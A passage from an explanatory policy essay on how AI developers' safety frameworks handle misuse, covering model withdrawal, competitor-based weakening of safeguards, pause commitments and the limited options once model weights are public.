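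*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 policy, argues that misuse of hosted models is relatively unworrying because a developer can withdraw a model that people are clearly misusing, and small-scale misuse will probably happen and attract attention before anything larger does. This is plausible for fraud or routine hacking, where many people try and some get caught. It is less reassuring for a skilled group with a secret scaffold, whose first visible attack could be large.

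Withdrawal also achieves little if users can switch to an equally capable model. Google therefore considers whether other public models already offer the same abilities with weaker protection. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, but if every developer follows it, each can cite the others' models as a reason not to act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor only if it says so publicly, the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's.

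Developers have made firmer promises about pausing in the past. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate. A right to pause lets a company respond to a failed retest, but customers and regulators can't be sure the company will use it. A developer could give them more assurance by stating before release what it will switch off, in what order and how quickly, if a later test result crosses the threshold.

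### After the weights are public

None of these restrictions can stop someone who has already downloaded the weights. The developer can take down the official download, and websites that host copies may agree to do the same. That will stop some casual users, but not anyone who already has the files. Releasing a later version with better safeguards doesn't help either, because attackers can keep using the old one.

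Cloud providers can still refuse to offer the model as a ready-made service. This would matter most for large models, which need expensive hardware. But attackers could rent general-purpose computers and load the weights themselves, so providers would face the same difficulties with monitoring as before. Governments can prosecute people who misuse the model if they can find them.

Most of the remaining options protect potential targets. Goemans and colleagues give the example of companies that make DNA to order. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, which hinders an attacker however good their model is. Software maintainers can run the same weights and scaffold as an attacker and fix the flaws they find.

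A developer should therefore keep testing open models after release, even though it can't withdraw them. If a new scaffold makes an old model good at finding a kind of software flaw, the developer can privately warn the maintainers of affected software before publishing the result. How much this helps depends on whether the maintainers can distribute fixes before attackers discover the same scaffold.
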